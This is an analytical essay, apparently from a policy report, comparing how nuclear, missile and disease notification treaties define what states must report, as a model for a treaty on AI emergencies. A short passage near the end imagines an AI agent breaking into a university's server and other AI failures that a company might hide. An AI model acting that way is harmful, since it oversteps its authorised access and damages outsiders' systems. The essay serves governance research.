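A false alarm in 1979 shows how much room Article 3 leaves for interpretation. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to the president's national security adviser, to say that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained. The radar had in fact picked up a space object, according to *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. This is very close to the event that Article 3 describes, but a government could say that its officers had recognised the mistake in time, so there was never a risk of war and it had no duty to notify anyone.

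On 9 November American computers falsely reported a full Soviet attack. The apparent cause was a routine test of an overworked computer system, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Four days later the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to President Carter. It begins "Reports have been received", which suggests that Brezhnev had learned of the alarm from such reports rather than from an American notice. He called the danger tremendous but didn't accuse the United States of breaking the 1971 agreement. A violation would have been hard to prove because the computers had displayed missiles that did not exist, so a lawyer could argue that the warning system had detected no "objects".

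American officials disagreed about how to answer the letter. People at the Pentagon saw it as a polemical ploy, according to Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). An official at the US State Department (1979) objected that false alerts of this kind were not rare, and asked whether Washington wouldn't worry if it heard of a similar one in the Soviet Union. The official also thought the draft reply was needlessly rude. The two governments had no neutral body to decide what they owed each other, if that question came up at all.

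Moscow had even stronger reasons to stay silent in September 1983, when its warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not escalate it. The public learned of this only in the 1990s. By giving notice, Moscow would have revealed to the Americans that its new and expensive system could not be trusted, at a time when Soviet leaders feared a first strike. It would also have drawn attention to whoever was to blame. The Soviet government could have persuaded itself that Petrov's judgement had removed the risk, and that the event therefore no longer met the test in Article 3.

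A state that fails to give notice isn't always acting in bad faith. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally try to keep their treaties and that much apparent non-compliance comes from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to change. Vague wording leaves some cases in which nobody can say exactly what the treaty forbids. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, judges that even accidents that could have set off a nuclear weapon would probably not have led to escalation in most cases. If that is right, an honest official could apply the 1971 test to most nuclear accidents and conclude that no notice was due. This is a reason to prefer a list even when distrust isn't a concern.

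### What a list leaves out

Chayes and Chayes also warn that precision creates loopholes, as it does in tax codes. The 1988 agreement has a large loophole because it mentions only ballistic missiles. Between 2017 and 2019 Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile of intercontinental range, at least 13 times without notice, according to analysts cited by Шульга (2026) in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*. Those tests did not violate the 1988 agreement. Cruise missiles fly low and are harder to track than ballistic ones, so the agreement omits roughly those launches for which other states would find notice most useful.

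This is a general difficulty with the case for lists. Negotiators agree most easily to list events that the other side would detect anyway, and notices of those events add the least new information, though they still add some. Radar can show that a missile is rising, but early in the flight it can't show that the launch is only a test, and 24 hours' notice of the date and target area is strong evidence that it is. After an accident inside a laboratory or a silo, the other side may have no information except the notice. Negotiators can also leave likely embarrassments off the list, so moving discretion from the duty officer to the negotiator doesn't eliminate abuse of power.

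In 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed after flying more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. Cruise missiles aren't on the list of launches covered by the two countries' agreement. The countries had hotlines and a 2007 agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons, but India did not call, and it acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. Pakistan had detected the missile, but that was not enough to make India give prompt notice when no rule plainly required it.

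States sometimes report events that no list mentions. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert while the military line from the Pentagon to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state instead sent a message through the risk reduction centre, saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 2024 Russia notified Washington before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, although the Pentagon classed the missile as intermediate-range and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles and those launched from submarines. In both cases the notifier wanted to be believed. The United States didn't want Russia to respond to an alert aimed at somebody else, and Russia didn't want anyone to mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war. They offer little evidence about what states do when they would gain from silence, which is when a duty to notify matters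 most.

A general clause can still help an official persuade colleagues to call. The official can point to a signed obligation and, after 1977, to a prepared message, whereas without the 1971 agreement a proposal to tell Moscow about a malfunction would look like a favour to an enemy. The clause also gives the receiving state grounds to ask what happened. Under the protocol, a state that receives "ATOM 222" must urgently send whatever suitable information it has, which might have helped on the morning of Odom's telephone call.

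Here too the list has a practical advantage, because it lets junior staff send notices without consulting a superior each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe routine notices as "in essence preauthorized". By contrast, Drennon's procedures for the hotline required the president to approve an outgoing message. Once approved, a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes, about as long as Odom thought he had. Speed also depends on the recipient passing the notice to the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia's foreign ministry in advance about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the warning crews, and President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert.

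### Frequency or observability

The two agreements fit Kaplow's argument, since they set a rule for launches, which are frequent and much alike, and a standard for nuclear accidents, which are rare and varied. But launches are also visible from abroad, while most accidents are not, so the result would be the same if states simply specified whatever they could observe, regardless of frequency. Launches are planned, too, so a state can give 24 hours' notice of them, which it cannot do for accidents.

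We could separate the two explanations by looking at events that are frequent but hidden, or visible but rare. False alarms may be frequent but hidden. The State Department official in 1979 thought them common, and many of them must look alike to the people who handle them. Kaplow's reasoning would therefore favour a rule, such as a duty to report every alarm that reaches a certain level of alert. But the two governments left false alarms under the test of risk in 1971 and kept that test in 1976, when they were already writing a list. The difficulty of observing false alarms, or the secrecy around them, seems to have mattered more than their frequency.

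The stray missile covered by "ATOM 444" is a rare event, but the other side would almost certainly see it. The drafters could easily have required a notice every time, but they left it to the launching state's judgement. That choice fits Kaplow's argument but not the observability explanation. However, one entry in a secret protocol is weak evidence, and the drafters may just have copied the style of the entries around it.

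New START also required frequent notices about events that are harder to see than a launch, such as movements of missiles between bases. In 2022 the American office sent 1,182 notices under the treaty and received 891. The list included events that satellites couldn't show, and the two sides added inspections so that each could check on the ground some of what the other reported. States can therefore make some events easier to observe by paying for inspections. Frequent, uniform events justify the expense because the same inspectors and forms serve many times. In that respect, Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of writing a rule also applies to the cost of verifying compliance with it.

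The sample list for AI emergencies includes both events that other states would notice and events that are easier to hide. A state will certainly notice an attack on its infrastructure that shuts down its power grid, although it may not be able to show that an AI system caused it or where the system came from. A theft of model weights is much easier to hide. Listing such thefts makes the duty to report them clear, but a government that doubts its rival's honesty gains little unless it can find out about thefts its rival doesn't report.

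## The 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents

The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union gave no other country a right to a warning. When a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials worked out that the fallout came from the east, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. By then, people in the path of the fallout had lost two days in which they could have kept children indoors and cows off the grass.

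Governments considered a binding treaty after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, but they expected it to take time and decided to start with guidelines, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, issued the guidelines in 1985. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments completed a treaty in four months. The IAEA's board commissioned a draft on 21 May, experts from 62 countries wrote it between 21 July and 15 August, and the member states adopted it on 26 September. It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

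### A list and a test

Under the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), a state owes a notice only if an accident meets four conditions:

| Condition | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The accident involves a listed facility or activity | Six entries, such as "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and "any nuclear fuel cycle facility" | Rule |
| Radioactive material escapes | A release "occurs or is likely to occur" | Rule for an actual release, standard for a likely one |
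| It crosses a border | The accident "has resulted or may result" in a transboundary release | Rule for an actual crossing, standard for a possible one |
| It matters abroad | The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" | Standard |

An official can easily tell whether a building is a nuclear reactor. The last condition is much harder to apply, because the convention doesn't set a radiation level or define the term. The official has to estimate how much radiation might reach a neighbouring country and decide whether that amount matters.

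In the sample treaty on AI, an event on the list triggers the duty to notify by itself, whereas in the 1986 convention a listed accident must also pass a test of significance. The convention therefore has a weakness of lists, because it leaves some accidents out, and a weakness of standards, because a notifier can dispute whether a listed accident is significant.

The duty is more definite once it applies. The state must notify the affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith", and then supply eight kinds of information, including the cause, the composition of the release, the weather forecast and the results of monitoring. But it only has to supply what it knows at the time, and "forthwith" is vaguer than the 24 hours in the missile agreement.

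The main omission is nuclear weapons, though military reactors are covered because the first entry applies to any reactor. The experts argued about this omission until their last day, according to the minutes in the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986). Seven countries, including France, India and Japan, wanted a duty to report any nuclear accident that could matter abroad. The American expert said weapons accidents were not a great enough hazard to justify detailed obligations, and also cited national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

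The experts settled on Article 3, which says that states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 doesn't cover. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents with effects abroad, and the Japanese expert hoped that states would treat the article as a legal obligation. Article 3 also lets a government that doubts whether a release is significant report it without conceding that it had to, though the experts don't seem to have discussed this use.

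### Why "significance" has no definition

The delegates were in a hurry, and a numerical threshold would have been hard to agree on. The Swiss expert observed that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. Sweden's expert described the convention as a framework with rather general terms. Neighbouring countries could add "well-defined trigger levels" in their own agreements, which would require less bargaining because fewer parties would be involved. Cameron (1988) adds that the governments were determined not to lose national control over nuclear matters. Leaving the term undefined would help them keep that control.

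Any single figure would also have been too strict for some accidents and too lax for others, because the danger from a release depends on which isotopes escape, how far they travel and where it rains. The drafters could still have written a rule by setting a separate level for each isotope, but that would have taken much longer than four weeks.

Italy's expert objected that the state where the accident happened would decide for itself whether the release was significant, and refused to join the consensus on this article. The Swiss expert thought the trigger came too late for a treaty on early warning and asked for the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define significance "in concrete and uniform terms".

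Austria, Italy and Switzerland had jointly proposed another trigger, under which a state would have to give notice whenever a release led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. This is much closer to a rule, because a state that evacuates a town has already decided that the accident is serious, and foreigners may notice the evacuation. The Soviet Union would have had to give notice by 27 April at the latest, when it evacuated Pripyat, a day before the Swedish alarms. But a government that wanted to hide an accident could avoid the duty by leaving its own people where they were.

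Some experts opposed the proposal, arguing that the IAEA's board had asked only for a treaty on cross-border effects. Even this draft kept "radiological safety significance" as an alternative trigger, so the critics had not found a way to avoid the phrase.

### Fukushima

It is unclear how often states have formally invoked the convention, and there seems to be no public list of notices. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume mentions events that fell outside the convention's strict scope. The IAEA has made practical arrangements for such events, including a 24-hour emergency centre that takes advisory messages as well as formal notifications. Governments may therefore sometimes warn each other without anyone deciding whether the trigger applied.

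The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was a weak test of whether a state will reveal an accident, because television viewers worldwide saw the explosions. An expert team found that Japan had never implemented an IAEA convention on nuclear emergencies, according to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, a June 2011 news report. The report describes the convention as setting rules for cooperation with states that may need help, which fits the companion treaty on assistance better than the one on notification.

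Fukushima shows how widely governments can differ about the same radiation. In a survey described by NEA News, 28 countries told their citizens in Japan to follow the Japanese government's advice, while 12 recommended leaving a zone of 80 kilometres around the plant. The participating regulators could read updates of the survey on a secure IAEA website, so they had a way to compare their advice. If governments could disagree this widely about the danger near the plant, they could also disagree about whether a smaller release was "significant" to a country far away.

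### Ruthenium-106

The events of autumn 2017 were a better test, because nobody outside saw an accident. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Nuclear reactors produce this isotope, which doesn't occur naturally. Laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway reported it the same day.

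Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, later assembled more than 1,100 air measurements. The highest in Europe was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. At that level, one atom of ruthenium-106 decays about every six seconds in each cubic metre of air. This was harmless, but more than 17,000 times the typical detection limit of even the less sensitive laboratories in the network.

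The researchers used these measurements to trace the air over Zimnicea back to the southern Urals, where it had passed close to Mayak, a Russian complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel, on 25 or 26 September. They estimated the release at 250 terabecquerels, nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 that escaped in a 1993 explosion at another Russian reprocessing plant. An international commission set up by a Russian institute estimated about 100 terabecquerels. The filters showed almost nothing except ruthenium, which pointed to reprocessing, because a reactor accident would have released many other isotopes too. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, found that stable ruthenium on a filter from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. They considered Mayak the most likely source.

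No state notified anyone, and when the IAEA asked 43 countries on 7 October for their measurements and any known source, none declared an accident. On 20 November Russia's own weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the usual background near Mayak, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). (Masson and colleagues note that the air normally contains no detectable ruthenium-106, so a multiple of the background means little.) The state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any incident at its plants. In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere. But mountain stations had found less ruthenium than valley stations, the reverse of what a falling satellite would cause, and space organisations knew of no missing satellite.

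Outside measurements had limits. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018), from the French radiation safety institute, treats an incident at Mayak as just one possible explanation, and reports that Russia's nuclear regulator inspected the plant and found no incident. A French campaign group sampled soil at eight places around Mayak but could get no closer than about 16 kilometres, and only one sample was abnormal. ENSREG, the European regulators' group, asked to take measurements on site but did not receive a positive answer, according to its *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. The international commission met twice and reached no joint conclusion about the source.

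### What measurement can prove

If the release came from Mayak, it met the first three conditions of the trigger. A reprocessing plant is a nuclear fuel cycle facility, the ruthenium escaped, and it crossed many borders. It is much less certain whether the release was significant for another state. The IAEA said concentrations were "far below those requiring public protective actions", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* put the possible dose at one twenty-thousandth of the annual limit.

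The condition, however, is that a release "could be" significant, and nobody at the plant could have been sure on the first day where the wind would carry it or how much it would disperse. The accident was probably more serious close to its source. In the Associated Press' *Russia named as likely source of Europe radioactivity spike* (2017), a French agency says that if such an accident had happened in France, the authorities would have set up a perimeter to monitor health and food. If Russia had taken similar precautions, the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed might have applied, whatever the dose in Romania.

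When an accident is large, measurements can prove both that it happened and that the state had a duty to report it. The fallout from Chernobyl was clearly significant even without a definition of "significance", so states can hold one another to a vague duty if they can measure the result. Measurement isn't enough when an accident is close to the threshold. Air filters measured the concentration over Romania to within about 10%, but that couldn't settle an argument about "significance", which has no numerical definition.

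A precise threshold probably wouldn't have produced a notice in 2017 either. If the drafters had set it at the level where people need protection, Russia would not have had to notify anyone. If they had set it lower, Russia could still have given its actual answer, which was mainly that no accident had happened. To challenge that denial, other states needed access to the site, which the convention gives them no right to.

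Measurement also comes too late to replace a warning. Many laboratories change their filters once a week, so the first alert came about six days after the probable release. The ruthenium had gone from the air over Romania by 4 October, three days before the IAEA sent out its questions. If the cloud had been dangerous, people would already have breathed it in. The threat of detection may persuade a government to give notice early, but when it doesn't, the measurements mostly help to establish who was to blame.

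### AI failures inside a company

Radioactive dust leaves a site whether or not the operator wants it to, and it carries evidence of where it came from. Ruthenium-106 takes about a year to lose half its radioactivity, so scientists could keep studying the samples long after the denials. An AI failure inside a company's network may leave traces only in logs that the company can delete.

The closest equivalent to an air filter is probably the records of outsiders whom the system affects. When an agent enters a university's server, the university has its own logs, and several universities could notice a pattern by comparing their logs, much as the laboratories did in October 2017. This would work only for failures that spread beyond the company. The source would also be harder to trace, because an intruder can route an attack through other people's computers. A cloud provider might see that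 a customer's computers were unusually busy without knowing what they were doing.

For a failure that stays inside the company, other states would depend on an employee who talks or an inspector with access to the logs. An inspector needs the consent of the company or its government, which the European regulators failed to get for Mayak. A general clause for AI emergencies could therefore have some of the nuclear convention's outside check when a failure damages other people's systems, but it would have almost none for a stolen model or a dangerous test result, where an early warning could do the most good.

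Governments could try to improve detection. European states began setting up their radiation networks in the early 1960s and strengthened them after Chernobyl, so the laboratories of 2017 could draw on decades of work. Argentina's expert complained in 1986 that the drafters had dropped an article requiring affected states to send their contamination measurements to the IAEA. The Ring of Five later did much of this informally. An AI treaty could include such an article from the start, requiring a state whose systems were attacked to share its logs even if the state where the attack began said nothing.

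## Disease notification: from a list of diseases to a set of questions

Governments had to report epidemics long before they had to report nuclear accidents, and for most of that time the duty applied to a short list of diseases. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted common sanitary regulations in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969, when the list had six diseases. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left, and a government that found a case of any of them had to tell WHO within 24 hours.

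This trigger was easy to apply, because a laboratory can establish whether a patient has cholera. But governments often failed to report outbreaks, since the news led other countries to turn away their travellers and goods, and WHO had no power to punish governments that stayed silent. In 1995, WHO's members decided to rewrite the Regulations. The briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* traces the decision to inconsistent compliance during three outbreaks: cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. Cholera and plague were on the list but Ebola was not, so the Regulations already had problems with both withheld notices and unlisted events.

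### SARS

The rewriting was still unfinished when a new and often fatal kind of pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), appeared in southern China. The Chinese government later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002. Eleven days after that date, a system that WHO ran with Canada to scan news media in several languages picked up signs of an influenza outbreak in the area. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that WHO asked the Chinese government for more information and the government dismissed the request. WHO asked again on 10 February, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia.

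The next day Beijing reported 300 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, where he infected residents and international travellers. SARS eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* gives estimates of $30 billion to $100 billion for its cost to the world economy.

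The Chinese government took 87 days to report the outbreak, but the list did not require it to report SARS, a new disease that nobody could have listed by name beforehand. WHO's rules also did not let it alert other members without the consent of the country concerned. It issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 anyway, and Ge describes SARS as the first time WHO published such information over a government's disapproval.

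After SARS the negotiations moved quickly. States agreed on the new Regulations in May 2005, and these came into force in June 2007.

### Annex 2, step by step

Under the new trigger, a state must tell WHO about every event that might be a "public health emergency of international concern". The Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. This definition is about as vague as "radiological safety significance" in the nuclear convention, but the health negotiators also wrote Annex 2, a flowchart that shows officials how to apply it. The current version appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

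An official starts by sorting the event into one of three boxes:

| Event | Examples | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| A single case of one of four diseases | Smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, SARS | Notifies WHO |
| An outbreak of a disease known to spread fast and do serious harm | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, or a regional concern such as dengue | Answers four questions |
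| Any other event of potential international concern | An illness of unknown cause, a contaminated food | Answers four questions |

The questions are:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. If it answers yes to fewer, it can wait, but it must reassess the event when it learns more. The annex also breaks the four questions into 11 smaller ones and gives non-binding examples. For instance, illness among health staff suggests a serious impact, and an unknown germ makes an event unusual.

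Governments hide outbreaks mainly because they fear restrictions on trade and travel, but the fourth question in Annex 2 makes a well-founded fear of restrictions a reason to notify. Even a request for information from foreign officials or international media counts towards a yes.

A state must notify within 24 hours of assessing an event, but the notification article sets no deadline for finishing the assessment. An official who is still "assessing" after a week can argue that the 24 hours haven't started. States must also maintain the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which suggests a total limit of three days, but this requirement appears in a list of capacities that each country should build, not in the notification article. Several states, including India, Russia and the United States, proposed adding a 48-hour deadline to that article, according to the negotiating text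 that WHO (2023) published. The amendments adopted in 2024 left it out.

Suppose that 11 people in a port city are seriously ill with pneumonia. Two have died, three of the patients are nurses, and tests for influenza and SARS are negative. The report reaches the national health office at nine on Monday morning. None of the four always-notifiable diseases fits, so the official turns to the questions. The deaths and the sick nurses make the impact serious, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual. Two yeses are enough, so the official doesn't need to predict whether the disease will spread. The office should finish its assessment by Wednesday morning at the latest and notify WHO by Thursday morning.

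Now suppose that on Tuesday the laboratory finds *Legionella*, a familiar bacterium, in the hospital's cooling tower. The impact is still serious, but the event is no longer very unusual, and *Legionella* hardly ever passes between people. The decision depends on the risk of travel restrictions. One of the smaller questions is whether the event has occurred "in an area of intense international tourism", and the port is full of cruise passengers. An official who follows the annex literally answers yes and must notify, while a colleague who considers whether any government would restrict travel because of a faulty cooling tower answers no and does not notify.

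### How far officials agree

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey that measured how often officials disagree like this. The researchers sent ten short descriptions of invented events to the national offices responsible for communicating with WHO, and offices in 142 countries replied. For each event, the office answered the four questions and then decided whether it had to notify WHO. Seven public health experts did the same exercise, and the researchers used an answer as the standard only if at least five of the seven gave it.

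On six of the events, between 76% and 91% of the offices said that a notice was due. On the other four they were almost evenly split, with majorities of only 54% to 60%. The experts thought that five events required a notice, and a median of 82% of the offices agreed with them. They thought that four did not, and there a median of only 51% agreed. The mistakes were therefore mostly needless notices. (The experts couldn't agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the offices would have reported.)

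Much of the disagreement was over how to interpret ordinary words. The offices disagreed on whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was "serious", because the annex doesn't specify how large a rise has to be. Most of them thought a bacterium that resisted every antibiotic was serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also "unusual or unexpected". Haustein and colleagues remark that one could, somewhat cynically, call it expected, since resistance had been growing for years. The offices also disagreed about the risk of international spread, even for a pneumonia that resembled SARS and had killed health workers. Even the experts reached a clear view on only 27 of the 36 answers to individual questions.

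One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which a state must always report. It was among the six on which the offices largely agreed, but at least 9% of them did not say that they should report it. This may be partly because the survey made them answer the four questions about polio too, which the annex doesn't require. Still, the rule didn't guarantee the right answer. The offices agreed about as much on some unlisted events, such as heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water, so the standard was much worse than the rule only in doubtful cases.

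The offices didn't always follow the two-yes threshold either. In 15% of assessments their final decision contradicted their own answers, and 64% of the offices did this at least once. Usually their answers met the threshold but they decided not to notify. By the experts' standard, this discretion helped. If the typical office had applied the threshold strictly, it would have correctly decided not to notify for only one of the four harmless events instead of two, and it would not have caught significantly more of the events that mattered. But the survey respondents had no reason to hide an outbreak. A minister who wanted to protect the tourist season could use the same discretion to avoid reporting a real one.

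### Needless notices and missed events

Haustein and colleagues had only nine events with a clear expert verdict. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the annex on 175 real events, such as the appearance of new germs or drug resistance. An investigator applied the four questions strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

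| | Annex 2 required a notice | Annex 2 did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Of international concern (46)** | 44 | 2 |
| **Not of international concern (129)** | 80 | 49 |

The annex missed very little, but it produced nearly two needless notices for each useful one. At the costs assumed earlier ($100 million for a missed emergency and $1 million for a needless notice), the 80 needless notices together cost less than one missed emergency. Edelstein and colleagues also think the trade-off is worthwhile as long as states send few notices. If every country applied the annex strictly and often, WHO would have to sort through many more.

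The questions with the vaguest wording again produced the most disagreement. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later verdict only 50% of the time on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. This may be partly because the experts could check whether a disease had crossed a border or led to a travel ban, whereas "serious" remained a matter of opinion even with hindsight.

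The same data give a rough estimate of how many events a list would have missed. Of the 46 events that mattered, 19 (41%) involved a new pathogen, so even a list naming every disease known at the time would have missed them. In the earlier comparison of a list with a standard, the list lost its advantage once a third of emergencies were unlisted. The 41% is probably too high for disease in general, because the sample included only emerging infections, and counting ordinary outbreaks of cholera or yellow fever would lower the share. A list could also have included a generic entry for new pathogens, though officials would have needed some judgement to apply it.

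American experience fits Kaplow's reasoning about frequency quite well. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* reports that WHO had posted 24 events from the United States on WHO's secure website by the end of 2011, or about five a year. Half involved influenza, a recurring problem for which a specific rule makes sense. The others included botulism, Lassa fever, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. Negotiators would have been unlikely to write a separate entry for each of those, and a list of diseases would probably never have included an oil spill.

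The officials who apply the standard find it useful but would prefer it to be more like a rule. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 national offices, and 95% of those that answered said the annex was always or usually useful. Half of the offices wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and two thirds wanted more worked examples for training. Officials may also get better at applying the standard with practice, but a standard for rare events gives them few chances to learn. Haustein and colleagues found that agreement with the experts was higher among offices that used the annex more often, but 69% of offices had used it less than once a month or not at all in the previous year.

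### Late and withheld notices

These surveys measure what officials think they should report, but other people also take part in a state's decision. Anema and colleagues found that 40% of offices needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the national office seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it reports even a confirmed case of a disease on the always-notify list. Officers can send missile notices without asking anyone, but health officials can do the same for a listed disease only if their government has delegated the decision to them.

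Some notices are late because news travels slowly within the country. In January 2026, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described field epidemiologists who lacked staff and diagnostic tests and faced political and bureaucratic obstacles. A broad trigger helps only if the national office hears of the event, and national offices know much less about some of the events that the general clause covers. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 95% of respondents could obtain data on new influenza subtypes, but only 29% could for radioactive spills.

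Other delays are deliberate. *Concealing Disease*, which examined how quickly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that unwillingness delayed reports, as did weak surveillance. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% of the national offices said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share is probably higher, because officials have little reason to admit this.

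The fear of trade and travel barriers is reasonable. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of states imposed such barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and again in 2014 during the West African Ebola epidemic. Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency can itself provoke barriers. But reporting can also bring vaccines and medical help, and *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) describes governments as having incentives both for and against reporting.

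The threat of exposure may not be enough to make a state report an outbreak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restrictions will cost the state $100 million once other countries know about the outbreak, and that getting caught hiding it costs another $20 million in lost trust. Reporting costs $100 million, while silence costs, on average, $120 million multiplied by the chance of exposure, so silence is cheaper unless that chance is above 83%. If an honest report also brings $30 million in aid, the threshold falls to 58%. A very high chance of exposure or a generous reward for reporting could change the state's decision, but a better definition of "serious" would have little effect on it.

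### WHO's power to ask

The 2005 Regulations made it more likely that a government's failure to report an outbreak would be exposed. WHO may now act on reports from other sources, such as newspapers and doctors, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to reply and to send whatever public health information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other states what it knows. States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable, when they find a sick traveller or contaminated goods from abroad. The nuclear convention's drafters dropped a comparable duty to pass on contamination measurements.

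Under this procedure, a government can no longer settle the matter by privately deciding that an event isn't serious. It has to answer WHO's question, and answering falsely is riskier than saying nothing. WHO can ask about any event that "may" be an international emergency, without first proving that the government was required to report it.

Ge examined whether the reform changed states' behaviour. In Ge's model, WHO can already see how severe an outbreak is, and the reform only makes it easier for WHO to publish. States with close ties to the rich Western powers report outbreaks with or without the reform, because they expect more aid and fewer travel bans. States without such ties expect less aid and more travel bans, so they hide outbreaks when WHO needs their consent to publish. Once WHO can publish without their consent, they gain nothing by hiding them.

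To test this, Ge counted the outbreak bulletins that WHO published about each of 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measured each country's political distance from the United States by its votes in the United Nations General Assembly. After 2005, bulletins increased more for countries distant from the United States. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect. The result held when Ge left out bulletins with no sign that the government had cooperated, so WHO publishing more without permission doesn't fully explain it.

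The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the estimate more than quadruples when Ge allows for separate trends in each country. The same reform also widened the trigger for notification, but this applied to every state, so it doesn't easily explain why the politically distant ones changed most. WHO's new power explains this better, although SARS itself may also have changed states' habits.

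Reporting also seems to have become faster. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of WHO's reports with those on ProMED-mail, an informal email service for news of outbreaks, and found that the gap narrowed with the 2005 Regulations. The paper warns that a sharp drop in the gap in 2003, before states had agreed on the new text, might distort the result.

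### COVID-19 and the 2024 amendments

COVID-19 was the closest case to a repeat of SARS under the new trigger. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from the city health commission's website and media reports. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the Regulations allow. The earliest known patients fell ill in December, so WHO had official information within about a month, compared with 87 days for SARS. Annex 2 may explain some of the improvement, but so may faster laboratories, online news and the memory of SARS.

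The difficulty this time was getting a government to report promptly what its local doctors already suspected, not the wording of the trigger. A cluster of severe pneumonia with an unknown cause is both serious and unusual, so an official could easily have answered yes to two of the questions. In a November 2020 statement from WHO (2020), the chair of the committee reviewing the Regulations listed "the reluctance of some countries for early reporting" among the matters that needed study, along with possible incentives.

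Later stages were slow too. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The notification trigger did not cause this delay, because WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting a committee of experts.

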